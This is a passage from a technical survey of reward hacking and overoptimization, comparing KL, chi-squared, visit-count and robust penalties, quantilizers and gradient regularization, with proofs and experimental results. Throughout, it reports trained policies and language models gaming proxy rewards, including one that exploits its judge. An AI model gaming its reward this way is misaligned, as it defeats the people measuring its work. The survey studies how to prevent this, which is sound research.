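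Their experiments show how far ordinary training can move a language model from its base. They trained models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to write summaries of up to 53 tokens, using two methods that learn directly from preferences. The trained models diverged from the base model by 27 to 69 nats. With a divergence of 27 nats, a policy could always produce a kind of summary that the base model writes once in 500 billion attempts. The divergence was therefore too large to rule out bad summaries, though it doesn't show that these models wrote them.

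One of the two methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has no separate reward model. It treats the policy's log probability ratios, times β, as the reward and fits them to a fixed set of preferences. Its KL penalty therefore acts only on responses in the data. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely even when the implied reward is accurate on every response to which the base policy assigns any probability.

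In their example, the base model gives only two of three possible responses. Suppose DPO's implied reward is 0.01 too low for both, and β is 0.1. Each then has exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its ideal probability. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, for which there are no data. Because the base model never gives that response, the policy's divergence from the base model is infinite.

The second method, which Song and colleagues propose, adds a KL penalty computed on new outputs from the model. It reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 nats for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 nats for the larger one. For both models, GPT-4 chose this method's summaries more often than DPO's.

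Guarantees are much stronger if the error is small for every output. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves bounds on the loss under a condition of this kind, which rules out isolated large errors. It leaves extending the bounds to average errors under the current policy for future work. Song and colleagues consider accuracy at every output unrealistic for anything learned from examples.

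As an earlier section noted, errors on very unlikely outputs also have little effect on policy-gradient training, because an output's effect on each update is proportional to its current probability. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors of size Δ on a group of outputs change the final policy by at most ε (in total variation distance) if the group's initial probability is at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)),

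where T is the training time and B is the size of the largest feature vector in its simplified model. With Δ = B = T = 1 and ε = 0.01, a group with a probability of about one in a million is harmless. If training lasts twice as long, the guarantee covers only groups below about one in 24 billion.

The same paper offers evidence that average accuracy poorly predicts the results of optimization in practice. It trained each of four language models with 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. Ignoring ranking errors among low-scoring outputs usually improved the prediction, but giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help. So rare outputs were probably not the main reason that accuracy predicted the gain so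 poorly.

### An error that people make naturally

People often reward a step toward a goal as if it were part of the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this mistake can have the same effect as the contrived-looking spike at the worst possible state.

Their example has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, a step toward the goal with a reward of −1, and the goal with a large reward M. Each time the agent tries to leave the waiting state, it reaches the step with only a small probability ε. From there, it can stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal, which leads back to the waiting state. The true objective is the average reward over a very long run.

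The best policy always tries to move and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) on average, which is about 1 when M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. The worst policy stays at the step forever and earns −1.

The *value* of a state includes the rewards that will follow it. Relative to the waiting state, the goal has a value of about 999, and the step has a value of about 997 because it leads directly to the goal. If the proxy is a mixture of 99.7% reward and 0.3% value, the rewards for waiting and for the goal hardly change, but the reward for the step rises from −1 to about 2. Under this proxy, always moving still earns about 1 on average, while staying at the step earns about 2. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the step forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

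In this case, any share of value above about 0.2% is enough. Theorem 1 of the paper states that for any fixed minimum share, however small, the proxy's optimum is the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The average error would barely reveal the problem. Under the best policy, the agent is at the step about a thousandth of the time, so the proxy's average error on that policy's runs is only about 0.003. Optimizing the proxy then leads the agent to spend all its time at the step.

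A standard way of learning rewards can produce this mistake. People compare short segments of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards within each segment. But they may also consider what each segment will lead to. If they do, and they compare single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant (Theorem 2). The reward model then predicts people's choices perfectly, but in the three-state example, optimizing it leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), a threshold barely above 1 when ε is small (Theorem 3). Longer segments produce a mixture of reward and value.

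Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which agents learned Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. Finishing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect that reward only once. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it kept receiving learned reward for being close to success. The boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of racing behaved similarly.

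*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* reports a related problem with partial credit. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model was trained to follow two instructions at once, with half the reward for each. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Following both would have maximized this proxy reward, but training stalled before reaching that optimum. When the model was rewarded only for following both, it learned both.

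These cases partly answer the objection that bad proxies are contrived. The mistake is natural, but the failure also requires an environment where the agent cannot visit high-reward states often and can remain in a low-reward state of high value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 covers only their three-state example and that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. Potential shaping also shows that rewarding progress is not harmful in itself. In this average-reward setting, it would reward the agent for reaching the step, add nothing for staying there, and subtract the same amount when the agent returned to the start.

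### Less optimization or better data?

Cross and colleagues prove all their theorems for the limit of unlimited optimization. In the railway example, starting from equal probabilities, tilting with β = 1 lowers the expected human value only from 0.50 to 0.49. With β = 0.1, the trains crash 70% of the time and the expected human value is 0.26.

A spike is also a coverage problem that new data can correct. A developer would need about a million samples from the base policy to see a one-in-a-million output once. If optimization has raised that output to 9.5% of answers, about ten samples are enough. New ratings of the optimized policy's outputs would therefore reveal the error, if raters can recognize it and a few bad outputs do no lasting harm. The DPO failure requires even less optimization, since a small error in the implied reward can move probability to responses that nobody has rated.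 Sampling from the model during training addresses this failure directly.

Treating means as ends is harder to correct. The disaster in the three-state example occurs only if the agent fully optimizes the proxy, but a KL penalty may not distinguish the best policy from the worst. If the base policy chooses at random between moving and staying, a policy that always moves and one that always stays at the step both diverge from it by about 0.69 nats per decision. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the reward model already predicts them correctly. The developer has to change how the learning method interprets people's choices, or have people judge what the trained agent achieves over a whole run.

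## Do other regularizers succeed where the KL penalty fails?

A KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become, so a policy can make a one-in-a-million output common while adding a few nats to the KL divergence. Other regularizers penalize such outputs more heavily, limit how much more likely they can become, or steer training away from them in some other way. Each needs its own assumption in place of light tails or independence.

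### The chi-squared penalty

Let w be an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²] = E₀[w²] − 1,

which equals C² − 1, where C is the coefficient from the previous section. KL divergence averages ln w over the new policy's outputs, while chi-squared divergence averages w − 1 over them. An output that has become a million times more likely contributes about 14 to the first average and about a million to the second.

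In the power-law example, putting 0.001% of probability above 1,000,000 raised the average error as much as putting 1% above 1,000, at a far lower KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence is about p²/q, where q is the base probability of the large errors and p is their new probability. It is about 100,000 for the 1% policy and about 100,000,000 for the 0.001% policy, so a policy can no longer raise the proxy with only a small penalty by moving to rarer and larger errors.

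By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a quantity with standard deviation σ under the base policy changes by at most σ√χ². If σ is the error's standard deviation, the argument that limited the harm under a KL penalty now gives

gain in V ≥ βχ² − σ√χ² ≥ −σ²/(4β)

at the optimum with a penalty of βχ². This holds for any dependence between error and true utility, and the errors may be heavy-tailed as long as the proxy and the error have finite variance. The power-law errors have a variance of 0.75, so at β = 1 true utility can fall by at most 0.19.

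The new assumption, finite variance, can fail. If the chance of an error above x were x^(−1.5), the mean would be finite but the variance infinite. Moving 0.001% of probability above a million would then give a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1, and moving proportionally less probability above still higher thresholds would bring the divergence toward zero. Samples can't establish whether the variance is finite, just as they can't establish whether the tails are heavy. A reward with fixed upper and lower limits always has finite variance, though that variance may be large.

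For a single decision, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by w = 1 + (U − E₀[U])/(2β), where U is the proxy reward, provided that no output's proxy reward is more than 2β below average. This ratio grows linearly with the proxy reward, rather than exponentially as it does under the KL penalty. Expected true utility V changes by exactly Cov₀(V, U)/(2β), so if the proxy reward is bounded below and positively correlated with true utility under the reference policy, optimizing it with a strong enough penalty improves true utility.

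With a weaker penalty, the optimal policy drops outputs below a cutoff and favours those furthest above it. If true utility V is normal and independent of the power-law error, its average returns to its base value as β approaches zero, as it also does when a developer accepts outputs above a rising threshold. The chi-squared penalty limits the harm from heavy-tailed errors, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization.

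Huang and colleagues, who argued that KL regularization is too weak for training on fixed preferences, propose a chi-squared penalty for language models. A simplified calculation shows the advantage. Suppose the proxy's root-mean-square error on the base policy's outputs is e. Let C* be the coefficient of a good policy and C′ that of the policy that maximizes the proxy minus βχ². The second policy's true reward falls short of the first's by at most

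C*e + βC*² + (C′e − βC′²).

The bracket never exceeds e²/(4β), however far the trained policy has moved. Setting β = e/(2C*) makes the whole bound 2C*e. If e is 0.01 and the good policy produces the top 1% of outputs, C* is 10 and the loss is at most 0.2. The data therefore have to cover only the good policy, while the earlier bound also required them to cover the trained policy. A developer can estimate e from held-out ratings but has to guess C*.

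Their method changes DPO's expression for the reward from β ln w to β(w + ln w). If one response has w = 1 and another has a reward 10β higher, the second response's w would be about 22,000 under DPO and about 9 under the modified rule.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee from their definition of a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated in ordinary driving. But a self-driving car that optimizes average speed stops on the on-ramp indefinitely, so highway traffic never has to slow down for merging cars, but everyone behind the car is stuck.

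To derive the bound, we scale the visit counts to sum to one and let w be the ratio of the new counts to the base counts. Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

1. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for is L = Z̃ − rZ. Under the base policy it has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy its average is E₀[(w − 1)L]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √χ² · √(1 − r²).
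3. The gain in Z̃ is r times the gain in Z plus the average of L. Rearranging gives

gain in Z ≥ (1/r) · [gain in Z̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The new policy may visit only states and actions that the base policy also visits, since otherwise χ² is infinite. In the original units, the objective based on the bound is the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is now the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The base policy has zero gain and zero penalty, so the optimum can't have a lower true reward than the base policy.

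The bound works in the case where the angle-based stopping rule failed, in which the delivery robot's base policy left only 1% of parcels in the rain and split the rest evenly between the other two actions. The correlation of 0.98 between the proxy (0, 4, 3) and the true reward (0, 1, 3) was a misleading estimate of the angle, but it is the correct input for the bound, which gives λ = 0.30. Always leaving parcels in the rain raises the proxy by 2.5 but incurs a penalty of 3.0. The best policy under the penalty hands over about 95% of parcels and leaves 5% in the rain, which raises the true reward from 1.50 to 2.89.

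The condition for a guaranteed improvement has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, but it uses a correlation that a designer can estimate by rating a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The angle in the stopping rule can't be estimated this way. For learned rewards, Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that the correlation r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most ε times the true reward's variance.

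The guarantee rules out harm but doesn't ensure improvement. For every correlation r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy is better under both rewards but the lower bound is never positive. This happens because part of the variation in the rewards comes from starting states, which the policy can't change. With a single decision per run, the bound can be positive only if the policy controls more than 1 − r² of the proxy's variance. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward over prompts and answers, but 70% of its variance comes from differences between prompts. The policy then controls only 30% of the variance, and it would need to control more than 36%. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards removes this obstacle if they remain positively correlated.

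### Visit counts and action probabilities

Developers usually penalize changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such penalties cannot give a similar guarantee in general. They prove this for any increasing function of any divergence in a broad class that includes KL and chi-squared. For each penalty, they construct an environment in which some policy improves the penalized proxy but lowers true reward.

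In this construction, an agent can leave a good state for a bad one, from which it never returns. The true reward is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the proxy reverses these values. Two other states, which the agent can't influence, make the overall correlation positive. Suppose the correlation is 0.5, γ is 0.99, and the base policy leaves the good state with 1% probability per step. Raising this to 2% increases the average proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount. The average KL divergence between action probabilities is about 0.0003 nats per step, so even at β = 100 the penalty would be smaller than the gain in proxy reward.

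The action penalty applies only while the agent is choosing whether to leave, but the consequences last for the rest of the run. A visit-count penalty also penalizes the extra time in the bad state. In this example √χ² is 0.166 and the penalty is 0.144, which exceeds the proxy's gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient, where the proxy includes the cost of insulin, shows the difference. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has action probabilities similar to the base policy's, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

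For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same. They can differ when the model uses tools or holds a conversation, because people and other systems affect which states it reaches.

Visit counts are harder to penalize because nobody can calculate them directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate ln w. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward at each step.

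### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four simulated environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Action KL | Action χ² | Visit-count KL | Visit-count χ² |
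|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Penalizing visit counts made a large difference for glucose and tomato watering and a small one for traffic. A version that counted only states did better in the pandemic environment, where its KL form reached −10.24, but its chi-squared form scored −2.18 in traffic, barely better than the base policy. Training on the true reward reached −2.65 in the pandemic environment, so even the best penalty achieved less than half of the possible improvement there.

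They also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model on a 70-million-parameter reward model, with an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. The KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a small difference, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. A GPT-4o mini judge compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. It preferred the answers from the chi-squared runs 52% to 54% of the time and those from the five KL runs 12% to 54% of the time, so at least one KL run had hacked its reward.

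These results are optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty weights using the true reward. In the traffic environment, a quarter of the best visit-count χ² weight gave a true reward of about −54,000, nearly as bad as no penalty. A very strong penalty also did harm in the glucose environment. Setting λ to the proxy's standard deviation, which is safe under the theorem for any positive correlation, gave about −113,000, well below the base policy's −72,600. An exact optimum couldn't have scored below the base policy, so training must have missed the optimum or misestimated the visit counts.

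### Planning for the worst correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. It trains the policy to maximize its reward under the worst of them. If p is the gain in Z̃, the worst possible gain in Z is

r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²).

The true reward consists of r times the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the remainder lowers true reward as much as possible through the part of the policy change that doesn't increase the proxy, which is why p² is subtracted from the divergence. This bound is at least as high as that of Laidlaw and colleagues and is positive for exactly the same policies, so it can guarantee a larger improvement, but only where the earlier bound already guaranteed some. For the delivery robot with a correlation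 of 0.98, the worst-case method leaves 2.6% of parcels in the rain instead of 5%, and true reward is 2.95.

In experiments, the method had much better worst-case rewards than ORPO. In the traffic experiment, its worst case was 268 standard deviations below the base policy's average, compared with about 19,600 for ORPO. But the base policy scores 0 on this scale, and the general worst-case score was negative for every trained policy. By the paper's measure, therefore, none of the trained policies was guaranteed to improve on the base policy under every correlated reward.

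The method's actual true reward was lower than ORPO's in three of five environments: traffic, tomato watering and language-model training. It was higher in the glucose environment and in the pandemic environment, where this run of ORPO ended below the base policy.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This rules out many implausible rewards, and the worst-case scores became positive, at 0.20 in the traffic environment and 0.65 in the pandemic environment. When the evaluation instead used the true reward's features, including some that were missing from training, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The designer therefore has to know which features matter, which is the knowledge missing when a proxy is incomplete.

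Both versions need a value for r, which a developer can estimate from true ratings of some of the base policy's behaviour. For example, 100 ratings with a sample correlation of 0.8 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to 0.86 if the rewards are roughly normal. Without ratings, the paper recommends starting with a moderate value. The choice had a large effect in tomato watering, where training with r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but r = 0.7 gave 0.16, below the base policy's 5.96.

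### Can any penalty weight select the desired policy?

A penalty that prevents hacking may also prevent the improvement the designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four gridworlds. In each, they trained a safe policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy on the proxy reward, and a desired policy on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its proxy reward minus λ times the divergence of its visit counts from the safe policy's, and checked whether any weight λ ranked the desired policy first.

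The weight λ must be small enough for the desired policy to beat the safe one and large enough for it to beat the hacking one. Suppose the safe, desired and hacking policies have proxy rewards of 5, 8 and 20 and divergences of 0, 2 and 3. The desired policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 1.5 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 12, so no weight works.

Opryshko and colleagues used both KL divergence and √χ², with ten training runs per gridworld. When the probability of choosing an action rose smoothly with its estimated value, a suitable weight existed for every run in one gridworld and for none in the other three. When the policies took the action with the highest estimated value 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0% to 60%. The exact percentages should be read with some caution because the paper prints the second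 condition with the inequality reversed for the usual case, in which the hacking policy is further from the safe one.

The test considers only three policies. A penalty that can't select the desired policy might still select one that improves on the safe policy, which is all that Laidlaw and colleagues aim for. The base policy also matters. In their tomato-watering experiment, it was trained on the true reward and then made to act randomly 10% of the time, so a better policy was close by.

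Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experiences rather than penalizing its distance from a safe policy. When a new experience has an unexpected reward, the agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both resulting policies using its current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If both scores are within ε of the policies' true expected rewards, the policy simulated with an accepted experience is at most 2ε worse than the one simulated without it.

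The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks. The agent must first learn its estimates from initial data free of hacking. These data may explain much of the success, since freezing the reward model learned from them worked equally well in five of the seven tasks. The method also wouldn't stop the boat from circling for power-ups if the reward model had already learned to reward them.

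### Limits on the probability ratio

Instead of penalizing large values of w, a developer can cap them. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), which Laidlaw and colleagues cite as an alternative approach, proposes an agent that ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each of these actions becomes 1/q times as likely as before. If c is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

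E_π[c] = E₀[w · c] ≤ E₀[c]/q.

Best-of-n sampling satisfies a similar bound. It can return an output only if that output is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n times the output's probability under the base policy. The expected harm is therefore at most n times the base policy's. If one output in a million does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, the base policy's expected harm is 0.001, and best-of-100 sampling raises it to at most 0.1.

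This bound requires only that the average harm under the base policy be finite. It doesn't depend on the proxy's errors, so it holds even when they have infinite variance, a case in which the chi-squared penalty fails. The bound is nearly exact in the worst case, when the harmful outputs are the ones with the highest proxy rewards.

Limiting harm in this way doesn't necessarily improve true utility. In the earlier threshold example, with normal true utility and independent power-law errors, picking from roughly the top 10% of outputs gains 1.28, while picking from the top one in a million gains 0.03. The stricter selection allows more harm and brings less benefit. If the proxy ranked outputs at random, the agent would gain nothing at any q.

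The assumption that replaces light tails is that the base policy does little harm on average, which sampling can partly check. If a developer finds no harmful output in a million samples, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million outputs are harmful. Choosing the best of 100 samples would then produce a harmful output at most about 0.03% of the time. But sampling doesn't measure how severe an unseen harm would be.

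The cap must also apply to a whole run rather than to each decision separately. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten successive decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. The bound would then barely limit a harm that required all ten steps, for much the same reason that small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in visit counts.

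### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues let the policy move away from the base policy but steer it toward regions where the proxy is likely to be accurate. Their method, *gradient regularization*, subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the expected proxy reward, so training favours flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely affect the proxy. It needs an extra gradient calculation at slightly shifted parameters.

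They argue that at a flat maximum, the policy seldom produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers, any such pair reveals an error in the proxy. More precisely, suppose the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most d, but a share P of the pairs the policy produces are similar answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than K, where K is larger than d. The proxy's average loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the true reward's by at least

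2 · (s(K) − s(d))² · P,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With K = 2, d = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.013.

This shows that sharp differences imply errors, but flat regions can contain errors too, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always uses a trick that a pass-or-fail judge accepts, every answer gets a reward of 1 and the gradient is zero. A penalty on the gradient is then also zero, so it can help only by keeping training from reaching that policy. In the experiment where a language model learned to exploit its judge, the gradient grew sharply as the true reward collapsed, and regularizing the gradient prevented the collapse.

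Gradient regularization also did better than a KL penalty with learned reward models, as judged by GPT. When a fixed rule graded a model's mathematics, gradient regularization kept the model from focusing too much on format. Periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy had a similar but weaker effect, leading training to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

A developer can measure the gradient during training, but the assumption about the true reward is harder to check because it requires a measure of similarity between answers. That measure would have to reflect meaning instead of wording, since changing one digit can turn a correct solution into a wrong one. The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. For language models, support for the method therefore comes mainly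 from the experiments.
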